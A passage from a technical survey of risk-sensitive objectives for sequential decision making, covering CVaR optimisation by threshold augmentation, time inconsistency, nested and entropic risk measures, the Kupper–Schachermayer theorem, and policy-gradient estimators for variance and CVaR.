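$$g(u)=\int_0^u\phi(v)\,dv$$

and the score is the mean of the return under these new weights. For CVaR, $g(u)$ is $u/\alpha$ up to a maximum of 1.

Yaari (1987) made this the basis of a theory of choice in which an agent transforms probabilities rather than payoffs, the reverse of expected utility. The actuary Shaun Wang proposed a smooth distortion for pricing insurance, $g(u)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\lambda)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and a larger $\lambda$ means more risk aversion. The table applies several distortions to the example.

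| Measure | Weight on −100 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 30 | Score of gamble plan | Score of safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 14.3 | −1 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −48.5 | −45 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.43 | −17.1 | −23 |
| Wang, λ = 1 | 0.389 | 0.160 | 0.451 | −25.4 | −32.8 |

The first three columns of numbers are the weights on the gamble plan's outcomes. CVaR gives almost no weight to the 30, which is why it alone favours the safe plan. If a designer mixes the mean into CVaR, the gamble plan scores higher once the mean's weight exceeds about 0.19.

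Acerbi called distortion measures spectral if $\phi$ never increases with the quantile, and these measures are coherent. VaR does not meet this condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones, although Hamel counts it as a special case.

A weight function that never increases is a weighted average of step functions, each equal to $1/\alpha$ up to some level $\alpha$ and zero beyond it. Each step is the weight function of a CVaR, so every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Kusuoka proved that, on a probability space without indivisible outcomes, every coherent law-invariant measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition is the lowest score over some set of such mixtures. The spectral measures are those that need only one mixture. One return has at least as high a CVaR as another at every risk level exactly when every risk-averse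 expected-utility maximiser finds the first at least as good.

### Solving the problem one threshold at a time

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), used the threshold formula to find the policy with the best CVaR exactly. They worked with costs, but the argument is the same for rewards. The agent maximises over policies and over thresholds, so it can do so in either order:

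$$\max_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(z-R)^+\big]\Big\}$$

With $z$ fixed, the inner problem is the expected-utility problem from the first section. Write $W_n(s,z)$ for the smallest expected shortfall below $z$ over $n$ steps from state $s$. The remaining threshold changes after each reward in the same way as the distance to a fixed target, so

$$W_n(s,z)=\gamma\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{n-1}\Big(s',\frac{z-r(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big)$$

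with $W_0(s,z)=z^+$. The agent adds the remaining threshold to its state, solves this recursion, and then searches for the starting $z$ with the highest score. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) dates such extensions of the state back to at least 1977, when a paper used a "summary space" for expected-utility problems.

Bäuerle and Ott also proved that if the run never ends and $\gamma<1$, the recursion has a unique solution among suitable functions. Under mild continuity conditions, the agent can then apply the same rule at every step, with the state and the remaining threshold as inputs.

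The remaining threshold also determines how the agent responds to risk. If every possible return lies below it, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, so the agent becomes risk-neutral. This is why the agent gambles in the bad branch of the first section's tree. Unlike an agent that only tries to reach a target, it still takes the size of its losses into account, but it accepts a chance of a much larger loss for a slightly higher mean return.

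If the agent is certain to reach the threshold, the objective ranks all its later actions equally. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with two steps, a discount factor of 0.4 and a risk level of 0.5. The agent can leave at a cost of 0.5 or wait at no cost. Waiting leads with probability 0.5 to a state that costs 1 at the next step, and otherwise back to the same choice. Waiting twice and waiting once before leaving both have a CVaR of $-0.4$, because the costly state makes up the worst half of outcomes. The second plan therefore counts as optimal at the start, although leaving adds an unnecessary cost of 0.5. Breaking ties by the mean, as for a fixed target, would prevent this.

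### The gambler's five bets

Bäuerle and Ott tested the method on a gambling problem. A gambler starts with 5 and plays five games, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. Before each game, the gambler can bet any whole amount up to the current capital. They simulated each policy 100,000 times, and the table gives the average final capital in the worst fraction of runs.

| Risk level | Best plan for that level | Always betting everything | Never betting |
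|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5 |
| 0.716 | 16.72 | 9.13 | 5 |
| 0.508 | 12.31 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.255 | 7.36 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.080 | 5.36 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.025 | 5.00 | 0 | 5 |

Betting everything each time has the highest mean, but it leaves the gambler with nothing about two-thirds of the time and 160 otherwise, so it scores 0 at the lower risk levels. At a risk level of 0.025, the best plan is never to bet, even though every bet is strongly in the gambler's favour.

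In the last game, a gambler who is below the threshold $z$ should bet exactly the amount needed to reach it, if the capital allows. Each unit bet up to that amount reduces the expected shortfall by 0.6, and each further unit only adds to the possible loss. A gambler who instead recomputes CVaR before the last game values a bet of $b$ at $b(1-0.4/\alpha)$ if the risk level $\alpha$ is at least 0.2, and at $-b$ if it is lower. At a level of 0.255, this gambler bets nothing, however far below the old threshold, and so departs from the plan that was best at the start.

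### What the search costs

Bäuerle and Ott call the computation "quite hard" in practice, because each threshold requires solving another MDP. In the gambling example, final capital is a whole number from 0 to 160. The best threshold for any plan is one of these numbers, so solving 161 MDPs is enough.

In other problems, the current state does not reveal the total reward so far, so the agent has to store a value for each combination of state and remaining threshold. With undiscounted whole-number rewards, one backward pass can cover every starting threshold, and the computation grows with the number of possible totals. With discounting, repeated division by $\gamma$ produces thresholds that do not fall on a fixed grid, so the agent must round them or interpolate between stored values. Hau and colleagues confirm that the method is correct, but note that many researchers consider it inefficient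 because the threshold added to the state is continuous.

As in the search for $y$ under a variance penalty, the best score as a function of $z$ can have several peaks. In the example with the disaster, the best score is $-45$ at $z=10$ and falls to about $-49.4$ at $z=11.1$, where the better plan changes from the safe one to the gamble. It then rises to $-48.5$ at $z=30$. A search that starts near $z=30$ and makes only small improvements will end at the gamble.

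Bäuerle and Ott show that the score changes by at most $1+1/\alpha$ per unit of $z$, which is 101 at a risk level of 0.01. The agent can use a much coarser grid than this bound suggests, because lowering $z$ by an amount $\delta$ cannot increase the shortfall and so reduces the score by at most $\delta$. A grid with spacing $\delta$ therefore contains a threshold whose score is within $\delta$ of the best, whatever the risk level. Errors in the expected shortfall matter more, because the formula divides them by $\alpha$. At a risk level of 0.01, an error of 1 shifts the score by 100.

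*Risk-averse autonomous systems* credits Bäuerle and Glauner (2021) with extending the approach to spectral measures. For a mixture of CVaRs at several levels, the inner problem is still an expected-utility problem with one running total, but the outer search needs a threshold for each level. With three levels and 400 candidate thresholds for each, an exhaustive search would consider up to 64 million combinations.

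The extended problem is also harder for a learning agent because the only penalty comes at the end of the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that researchers often cope with this sparse feedback by capping rewards or changing the risk level during training.

### A new threshold at every step

The threshold formula also explains why plans that maximise CVaR do not last. For a fixed $z$, the score at the start is an average of scores on the branches. If branch $i$ has probability $p_i$,

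$$z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\big]=\sum_i p_i\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)^+\mid i\big]\Big\}$$

This is the tower property, so an agent that keeps $z$ and subtracts from it the rewards it collects never has a reason to change its plan. An agent that recomputes CVaR on each branch replaces the common $z$ with the threshold that gives that branch its highest score. The average of the branches' CVaRs is therefore usually higher than the CVaR at the start, and equals it only if one threshold is best on every branch.

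In the example with the disaster, the agent plans at the start to take the certain 10. Suppose that the disaster does not happen and the agent reaches the choice:

| Calculation on arrival | Safe | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall below the old threshold of 10 | 0 | 1 | Safe |
| CVaR at 0.2, recomputed | 10 | 15 | Gamble |

The agent that recomputes CVaR raises the threshold for the gamble from 10 to 30 and takes the gamble. Measured from the start, the CVaR of its actual behavior is then $-48.5$ instead of $-45$. This happens at any risk level between 0.15 and 0.235. In the first section's tree, the agent planned to gamble and then played safe, so recomputing CVaR can make an agent either bolder or more cautious than its plan.

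The direction of the change depends on how much of the branch lies below the old threshold. At the start, the disaster makes up half of the worst fifth of outcomes. The other half, a probability of 0.1, comes from the branch without the disaster, which has a probability of 0.9. The agent therefore judges the gamble by only the worst ninth of its outcomes, which average 3. Once the disaster is ruled out, the agent judges the gamble by its worst fifth, which averages 15. In the first section's tree, the change is in the opposite direction, because the agent first judges the bad branch by all its outcomes and later by only the worst fifth.

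Bäuerle and Ott suggest that an agent could avoid the problem by choosing $z$ instead of $\alpha$ as its measure of risk aversion. It would then minimise the expected shortfall below a fixed amount, without using $\alpha$. This would suit a task in which a particular loss has a clear meaning, such as the point at which a firm becomes insolvent. It would be less suitable if the designer had no such loss in mind and chose CVaR to cover the worst outcomes of whatever plan the agent found. A threshold of 10 covers the worst fifth of outcomes in this example, but in a task with larger rewards it might cover nearly all of them or none.

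A committed agent keeps its risk level and its first threshold. Smith and Chapman call its plan a "pre-commitment policy".

### The adversary's second chance

*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which an agent can foresee that it will change its mind whatever it learns. A return depends on a first step that goes up or down with equal probability. After an up step, the return is 10 with probability 0.974, 2.5 with probability 0.02 and 0 with probability 0.006. After a down step, it is 10 with probability 0.991 and 0 with probability 0.009. At a risk level of 0.01, the CVaR is 0.625 at the start but 1 after either step.

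A naive agent with this objective would be certain to lose money. At the start it would exchange the return for a guaranteed 0.9. After the first step, whatever the outcome, it would value the return at 1 and pay the 0.9 plus another 0.05 to get it back, leaving it with the original return minus 0.05. A committed agent would refuse the second exchange, and a sophisticated agent would foresee that exchange and refuse the first.

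The thresholds again account for the difference. The best threshold is 2.5 at the start and after an up step, but it rises to 10 after a down step. This is because, after a down step, returns of 0 fill only part of the worst 1% of outcomes, and returns of 10 fill the rest. At the start, returns of 2.5 from the other branch could fill that space.

Artzner and colleagues explain the failure through the set of distributions in the worst-case formula. They show that an agent can compute a coherent measure backwards, step by step, exactly when this set is "stable by pasting". This means that combining the probabilities of the early steps from one distribution in the set with the later probabilities on each branch from others always gives a distribution in the set. CVaR's set lacks this property. With four equally likely outcomes and a risk level of 0.75, no distribution in the set gives an outcome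 more than 4/3 of its original probability, yet pasting three of them together can double the probabilities of two outcomes.

In the example with the disaster, the adversary at the start can multiply probabilities by up to five. It raises the probability of the disaster from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability of reaching the choice, gambling and getting 0 from 0.09 to 0.45. Under these probabilities, an agent that reaches the choice and gambles gets 0 with probability 0.9. If the agent recomputes CVaR on arrival, the adversary can raise the probability that the gamble pays 0 only from its true value of 0.1 to 0.5, so the gamble looks much safer than it did at the start.

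## Risk measures built to be time-consistent, from 2004

An agent that recomputes CVaR at every step gives the adversary in the worst-case formula a new chance to change the probabilities. One way to keep the agent's plan from changing is to include those later chances in the objective from the start. The agent scores the last step first, then works backward, replacing everything that follows each earlier state with its score. From about 2004, researchers in mathematical finance worked out which measures of risk have this form and what an agent gives up by using them.

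### Scores that agree across dates

A dynamic risk measure is a family of scores $\rho_0,\dots,\rho_T$, one for each date. The score $\rho_t(X)$ rates the final return $X$ using what the agent knows at date $t$, so it can differ from state to state. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, require four properties, given here for rewards:

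- Monotonicity: if $X\ge Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho_t(X)\ge\rho_t(Y)$.
- Cash additivity: $\rho_t(X+m)=\rho_t(X)+m$ for any amount $m$ that the agent knows at date $t$.
- Normalisation: $\rho_t(0)=0$.
- Terminal condition: $\rho_T(X)=X$.

Monotonicity and cash additivity together imply that the score on a branch depends only on what can still happen there. Suppose two returns agree on a branch and differ by at most $c$ elsewhere. Adding $c$ to either return off the branch makes it at least as large as the other everywhere. The agent knows at date $t$ which branch it is on, so by cash additivity this addition does not change the score on the branch. Monotonicity then makes the two scores equal there. The definition therefore excludes Machina's agent, whose choices depend on risks that did not materialise.

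The scores are time-consistent if they satisfy the recursive condition

$$\rho_t(X)=\rho_t\big(\rho_{t+1}(X)\big)$$

This is the tower property with a risk measure in place of the average. It is equivalent to the second definition of time consistency in the first section, under which a return that scores at least as well as another in every state tomorrow must also score at least as well today. A payment of $\rho_{t+1}(X)$ has a known size at date $t+1$, so its score then is its own value, which is also the score of $X$. Since the payment and $X$ have equal scores in every state tomorrow, the definition requires them to have equal scores today, which is the recursive condition. The converse follows from monotonicity.

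Write $\sigma_t$ for the measure $\rho_t$ when the agent applies it only to amounts that it will know one step later. Repeated use of the recursive condition gives

$$\rho_t=\sigma_t\circ\sigma_{t+1}\circ\dots\circ\sigma_{T-1}$$

Conversely, any one-step measures combined in this way produce a time-consistent family, called a nested risk measure. *Dynamic Coherent Risk Measures* (Riedel, 2004) and *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Adjusted Values and Bellman's Principle* (Artzner and co-authors, 2007) developed the theory for coherent measures, using the set of worst-case distributions associated with each measure.

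Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, also describe weaker requirements. One is that a return that scores at least zero in every state tomorrow must also score at least zero today. CVaR fails this test. The previous section described a return with a CVaR of 1 after either first step but only 0.625 at the start. If the agent must pay 0.9 for it, the scores are 0.1 in both states tomorrow and $-0.275$ today. Acciaio and Penner state that CVaR also lacks the other weak properties, but at a fixed risk level it has one of them. If a return's CVaR is negative in every state tomorrow, it is also negative today, because today's CVaR is never above the average of tomorrow's CVaRs.

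They also report that no time-consistent family of concave measures with a mild continuity property has CVaR as its initial score, so choosing different later scores cannot make CVaR time-consistent. A committed CVaR agent keeps to its plan only by using a threshold that depends on its plan for the other branches, and the scores defined here cannot include such a threshold.

### Nested CVaR on the tree

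With nested CVaR at 0.2, the agent in the first section's tree scores the gamble at $-100$ and the safe action at $-50$, so it plans to play safe in the bad branch. At the start, this plan gives $-50$ with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise, for a score of $-50$. The agent never revises the plan, but gambling in the bad branch would have a better static CVaR, $-40$. If the detour to a certain $-45$ is available, the agent takes it, as the sophisticated agent does.

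The two agents can still disagree, for example when the bad branch offers only the gamble. The run then has the same returns as the gamble plan, with a mean of 0 and a static CVaR of $-40$. Its nested CVaR is $-100$, so an agent that maximizes nested CVaR would accept a sure loss of 99 to avoid the run. The sophisticated agent would not, because it has no later choice to make and evaluates the whole run by its static CVaR.

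The difference follows from Acciaio and Penner's worst-case formula for nested CVaR, which lets the adversary multiply the probability of any next outcome by up to $1/\alpha$ at every step, instead of once over the whole run. In the tree, the adversary raises the probability of the bad branch from 0.2 to 1, and then the probability of losing the gamble from 0.4 to 1. The probability of both happening rises from 0.08 to 1, while static CVaR at 0.2 lets the adversary raise it only to 0.4.

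Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than the CVaR of the return. In the example with scores of 1 and 0.625, the nested CVaR at the start is 1 because both later scores are 1. After a down step there, the return is 0 with probability 0.009 and 10 otherwise. The static adversary can lower the probability of the down step, which lets it multiply 0.009 by 111 and make a return of 0 certain in that state. The nested adversary can multiply 0.009 by at most 100. Nested CVaR is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the CVaR of the return at the same risk level.

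Even with a nested measure, a plan that is optimal at the start can include suboptimal actions later. If the agent in the tree could choose between 10 and 5 on the good branch, the choice would not affect its initial score, which depends only on the bad branch. Backward calculation rules out such plans because it requires the best action in every state, including states that do not affect the initial score.

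### A Bellman equation for risk

Ruszczyński adapted nested measures to Markov decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). In a Markov risk measure, the one-step measure depends on the past only through the current state. For a discounted run without end, the resulting equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\sigma_s\big(V(S')\big)\Big\}$$

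where $S'$ is the random next state and $\sigma_s$ is the measure used in state $s$. With the mean as the one-step measure, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. For a coherent measure, $\gamma\,\sigma_s(V)=\sigma_s(\gamma V)$, so the equation gives the nested score of the usual discounted return. With entropic risk, it is the recursion from Kreps and Porteus's family, which keeps $\beta$ the same at every step.

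Standard value iteration works because a one-step measure cannot magnify errors. If two estimates of the values differ by at most $d$ in every state, then by monotonicity and cash additivity their scores also differ by at most $d$. Discounting shrinks the difference to $\gamma d$, so repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution, and the best actions form a stationary policy. The agent does not need a running total or a threshold. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) extends the argument to general state spaces and unbounded costs.

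Policy iteration is harder because evaluating a single policy requires solving an equation that contains a risk measure. Ruszczyński solves it with a version of Newton's method. For a coherent measure, the method finds the worst-case probabilities for the current guess, solves the ordinary linear equations with those probabilities, and repeats.

Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, drop the requirement that the measure be risk-averse, so the agent may be cautious in some states and seek risk in others, as people sometimes do when they gamble. They point out that infinite-horizon problems would be infeasible to compute if the measure depended on the whole history.

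Without discounting, the score may not be finite. In the earlier task, which gives a reward of $-1$ per step and ends with probability 0.1 at each step, the static CVaR at 0.1 is about $-32$, but nested CVaR is minus infinity at any risk level up to 0.9, because the adversary can raise the probability of continuing from 0.9 to 1 at every step. Results about undiscounted totals therefore require that the process end soon enough even under the altered probabilities.

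Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, study totals of this kind and show that a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one. This can happen even in a single step. Suppose the score is the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean, which is a coherent measure. One action returns 5 with probability 0.8 and $-5$ otherwise, and scores 1.4. The other returns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and scores 1.6. Taking the second action with probability 0.75 and the first otherwise scores 1.625. Randomising doesn't help in this way under CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture is never above the average of the CVaRs of its parts.

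### The Kupper and Schachermayer theorem

A nested measure can depend on more than the distribution of the final return. In the tree with only the gamble, nested CVaR depends on the 0.2 and the 0.4 separately, not just on their product. Most designers choose a risk measure for an agent with the distribution of final returns in mind, so they may want to know which time-consistent measures depend only on that distribution.

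Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, found that almost none do. Their assumptions are:

- The returns are all bounded random amounts on a space where a fresh, continuously distributed random draw arrives at each of infinitely many dates.
- The scores satisfy monotonicity, normalisation and cash additivity.
- The initial score is law-invariant, so $\rho_0(X)=\rho_0(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution.
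- The scores are time-consistent, in the sense that $\rho_0(X)=\rho_0(\rho_t(X))$ for every date $t$.
- The scores are relevant, which means that a return of $-\varepsilon$ with positive probability and 0 otherwise has an initial score below 0.

Under these assumptions there is a single $\beta$, the same at every date, for which

$$\rho_t(X)=-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\mid\text{what the agent knows at }t\big]$$

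The limit is the mean at $\beta=0$ and the worst case at $\beta=\infty$. Negative values of $\beta$ are allowed and describe a risk-seeking agent. Relevance excludes the limit at $-\infty$, the best case. The mean and the worst case are the only coherent measures left, so the theorem excludes CVaR at every risk level strictly between 0 and 1, and every mixture of such CVaRs. The theorem assumes neither risk aversion nor continuity.

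Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version that does not assume cash additivity. If the initial score is law-invariant, time-consistent, continuous and strictly monotone, and meets one further technical condition, it is the certainty equivalent $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(X)])$ of some utility function $u$. Expected utility thus follows from assumptions about scores, whereas Hammond derived it from assumptions about behaviour in decision trees. Adding cash additivity leaves only linear and exponential utility.

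Acciaio and Penner find that if the values of $\beta$ over time are fixed in advance, entropic risk is time-consistent only when $\beta$ is constant. The agent in Jaquette's example, whose risk aversion fades, does not contradict this, because its $\beta$ stays constant when measured in the units of the first step.

The theorem concerns measures that score every possible return. In a particular small problem, CVaR may still give the same plan at every date, and a designer can check whether it does.

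### Why only the exponential is left

Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough to reach the same conclusion. Treating everything after the first date as a single period reduces a process with more dates to this case. Their argument has four steps.

First, suppose a lottery $Y$ resolves after date 1 and is independent of everything before it. Its score at date 1 must then be the same in every state. If it were not, we could choose two events of equal probability such that the score is at least $a$ on the first and clearly below $a$ on the second. Let one return pay $Y-a$ on the first event and 0 elsewhere, and let another pay $Y-a$ on the second event and 0 elsewhere. The two returns have the same distribution, so they must have the same initial score. By cash additivity, the first return's score at date 1 is at least 0 in every state, while the second return's score is negative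 on the second event and 0 elsewhere. The first return's initial score is therefore at least 0, but relevance makes the second's negative, which is a contradiction.

Second, suppose chance picks one of several lotteries at date 1, with probability $p_i$ for lottery $i$. If lottery $i$ scores $c_i$ on its own, it also scores $c_i$ when chance picks it. By time consistency, the whole arrangement then has the same score as a lottery that pays $c_i$ with probability $p_i$. Under law invariance, scores depend only on distributions, so the agent can replace any part of a mixture with its certain equivalent without changing the score. This property is close to the independence axiom, and CVaR violates it on the tree.

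Third, Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti's theorem about averages shows that a score with this replacement property is either the worst case or $u^{-1}(\sum_i p_i u(x_i))$ for some continuous, increasing $u$.

Fourth, under cash additivity, adding $m$ to every prize must add $m$ to the score. This is possible only if $u(x+m)=a\,u(x)+b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on $m$ but not on $x$. Howard and Matheson reached the same equation, and its solutions are linear and exponential functions.

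Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof used a different method and needed an unlimited number of dates. For a coin toss that pays $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, they found the fixed amount that brings its score to zero. That amount determines a value of $\beta$ for each $\varepsilon$. They then approximated an arbitrary return by a random walk made of such tosses, stopped at suitable moments. However long the walk runs, its score and its entropic risk both equal its current position, so the two measures also agree on the return.

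### Allowing the score to depend on when information arrives

In a process with several dates, law invariance of the initial score is a stronger requirement than it looks. Beiglböck and colleagues compare two payments with the same distribution, one determined by a random draw at date 1 and the other by an independent draw at date 2. Law invariance requires both payments to have the same initial score, even though the agent learns the first payment earlier.

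They replace it with adapted law invariance, under which the score may also depend on how the agent's information develops. One step before the end, the agent has a distribution over final returns. A step earlier, it has a distribution over those distributions, and so on back to the start. Adapted law invariance requires two returns to have the same score only if this whole nested structure is the same for both.

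The restriction to entropic risk then disappears. For a relevant, time-consistent family whose initial score has a mild continuity property, adapted law invariance holds exactly when

$$\rho_t(X)=\sigma_t\big(\text{distribution of }\rho_{t+1}(X)\text{ given what the agent knows at }t\big)$$

for some law-invariant one-step measures $\sigma_0,\dots,\sigma_{T-1}$. These are the nested measures whose steps look only at probabilities. The one-step measure may change from date to date but not from state to state, so a Markov risk measure that is more cautious in some states than in others falls outside the theorem. If the family is coherent, each step is the lowest score over some set of mixtures of CVaRs.

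A designer who insists on time consistency and cash additivity must therefore choose between entropic risk and a score that depends on the timing of information. The timing can change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent faces ten independent chances of losing 1, each with probability 0.1. The table gives the loss under each measure, which is the score with its sign reversed.

| How the ten chances resolve | Nested CVaR at 0.1 | Entropic risk, β = 1 | Mean |
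|---|---|---|---|
| All in one step | 2.85 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Five in each of two steps | 3.81 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Two in each of five steps | 5.50 | 1.59 | 1 |
| One in each of ten steps | 10 | 1.59 | 1 |

In the first row, nested CVaR equals static CVaR. In the last row, the worst tenth of each step consists entirely of the loss, so every step is treated as a certain loss of 1. The resulting total of 10 has a probability of one in ten billion.

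The distribution of the total loss is the same in all four rows. An agent with nested CVaR would therefore accept up to 7.15 in extra loss to avoid learning any of the ten outcomes before the end, if it could not act on the information. Kreps and Porteus allowed for such preferences, which could give a machine a reason to switch off a sensor.

### How to read a nested score

The main objection to nested measures is that their scores have no simple interpretation in terms of the return. Static CVaR can be described as the average return over the worst tenth of runs, and a designer can check it by simulating many runs. Nested CVaR can't be read from a histogram of returns, because it averages the scores of the worst tenth of next states, and each of those scores is itself an average over the worst tenth of the states that follow, and so on.

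A milder risk level does not remove the problem. For ten chances that resolve one at a time, nested CVaR at a level of about 0.35 gives 2.85, the same as static CVaR at 0.1. For a hundred, it gives 28.5, while static CVaR at 0.1 gives about 15.5 because good and bad luck partly cancel over a long run. Entropic risk grows in the same way as nested CVaR. Kupper and Schachermayer note that the entropic score of a sum of independent risks is the sum of their scores, so a $\beta$ of about 2.36 gives 2.85 for ten chances and 28.5 for a hundred.

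Nested CVaR also depends on the length of a step. Suppose a risk is modelled as a hundred fair coin tosses, each winning or losing 0.1. At any risk level up to 0.5, each toss has a CVaR of $-0.1$, so the total is $-10$. If nearly the same risk is modelled as ten thousand tosses of 0.01, the total is $-100$, although the standard deviation of the sum is 1 in both cases. With entropic risk, the total hardly changes.

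Nested scores can be read in two other ways. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* connects them to distributionally robust decision processes, in which the agent maximises its average return against an adversary that alters the transition probabilities. The level in nested CVaR then limits how wrong the model may be at each step, instead of specifying a fraction of runs. A level of 0.1 allows any transition to be up to ten times as likely as it is in the model. A score of $-10$ for the ten chances is therefore reasonable only if the designer thinks that every 10% chance could be a certainty. If the true chance might be as high as 30%, a level of one third is more suitable and gives a loss of 3.

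In the other interpretation, from Acciaio and Penner, the nested score with its sign reversed is the smallest reserve of money that covers the final loss and whose adjustments from one date to the next are always acceptable under the one-step measure. This suits a firm that has to satisfy a regulator every day, but is less relevant to a machine whose designer cares about the total harm over a run.

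Nesting is most justified when the designer distrusts the model. A static CVaR agent takes the transition probabilities as given, so its figure of 2.85 is too low if a single mistake makes all ten chances worse. Nested measures allow for errors that recur at every step. They also give stationary policies and avoid the difficulty with Machina's proposal, under which the agent's behavior in an emergency depended on where someone chose to start the run.

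Nesting can perform poorly when the model is right and the true objective is a quantile or a tail average. In Hau and colleagues' cliff-walk test, the policy that applied a quantile one step at a time did far worse on the quantile it was meant to raise than a policy that maximised the mean.

### Fitting a nested measure to a plan

A designer who likes the plan that is best under a static risk measure might look for a nested measure under which that plan is also best. According to Shapiro and Li, the natural candidate is a nested measure with the same initial score as the static one. Among coherent measures with law-invariant steps, such a nested measure exists only when the static measure is the mean or the worst case.

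Shapiro and Li drop law invariance and build the one-step measures around a given policy. They assume that no alternative action is uniformly better than the given one, meaning that for each alternative there is an event of positive probability on which the given action does at least as well. Their one-step measure scores each alternative by the lowest value, on such an event, of its reward minus the given policy's reward. The given policy always scores 0 and no other policy scores above 0, so the given policy is optimal at every date.

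On the tree, this construction can support either plan. It holds the agent to the gamble by comparing the two actions on the event that the gamble wins, where the gamble gives 0 and the safe action gives $-50$. It holds the agent to the safe action by comparing them on the event that the gamble loses, where the safe action gives $-50$ and the gamble gives $-100$. The measure that favours the gamble therefore leaves out the loss of 100, the outcome a cautious designer would care about most. Shapiro and Li note that their measures depend on the chosen policy, so the existence of such a measure is not a reason to prefer a plan.

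The assumption is also more restrictive than the phrase "uniformly better" suggests, because Shapiro and Li state it for the reward at each step and ignore later rewards. In every state, no other action may be certain to give a larger immediate reward than the policy's action. This excludes a policy that accepts no reward now, when a certain one is available, in order to earn a larger one later.

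## Learning algorithms for risk-sensitive objectives, from 2012

Most of the methods described so far assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A learning agent has only sample runs, from the task itself or from a simulator, and must improve its policy using the returns it observes. It can adjust the policy directly, as policy-gradient methods do, or estimate future returns and use the estimates to choose actions.

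### Policy gradients for the variance

A policy-gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. For each run, it computes

$$D=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction $D$ makes the actions of that run more likely. The gradient of the average return is $\mathbb{E}[R\,D]$, which the agent can estimate by averaging over runs. The transition probabilities do not appear in $D$ because they do not depend on $\theta$.

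Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, extended the method to the variance, whose gradient is

$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[R^2D]-2\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[R]$$

The last term is a product of two averages, so a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of it, just as a single observation cannot give an estimate of a variance. Tamar and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, and changes the policy much more slowly than the estimates. If $m$ is the estimated mean, each run contributes $(R^2-2mR)D$ to the variance gradient. Because $D$ averages to zero, this equals $(R-m)^2D$ on average. To reduce the variance, the agent makes the actions of a run less likely in proportion to the squared distance of the run's return from the mean, whether the return was high or low.

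The estimate $m$ has the same role as the target $y$ in the earlier search for the best variance-penalised plan, and the method can get stuck in the same way. Tamar and colleagues aimed only for a local optimum because solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, and they prove that the method converges to one.

They tested it on an investor who can hold a liquid asset at a fixed interest rate or lock money into an asset that pays a varying rate and may default. Maximising the mean led to a risky policy, and limiting the variance to 20 led to a safer one with lower gains. They also maximised the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, and the resulting policy almost never bought the risky asset. The ratio can favour such low-risk policies even when their mean is lower. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, while a mean of 5 with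 a standard deviation of 1 gives only 5.

In *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) estimated the variance of a fixed policy's return by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each state's estimate using the next state's estimate. They proved that the method converges when the estimates are weighted sums of state features, so it can handle problems with too many states to list.

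### A gradient from the worst runs

The gradient of CVaR follows from the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold $z$, the score is $z-\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[(z-R)^+]$, and its gradient is $-\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[(z-R)^+D]$. The best threshold also moves as $\theta$ changes, but the score is flat in $z$ at its maximum, so a small movement has no first-order effect. Setting $z$ to the VaR gives, for continuous returns,

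$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R))\,D\ \big|\ R\le\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\big]$$

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this formula from the average over the tail and turned it into an estimator. The agent simulates $N$ runs, sorts their returns and takes the return in position $\alpha N$, rounded up, as the estimated threshold $\hat v$. The estimate is

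$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat v}(R_i-\hat v)\,D_i$$

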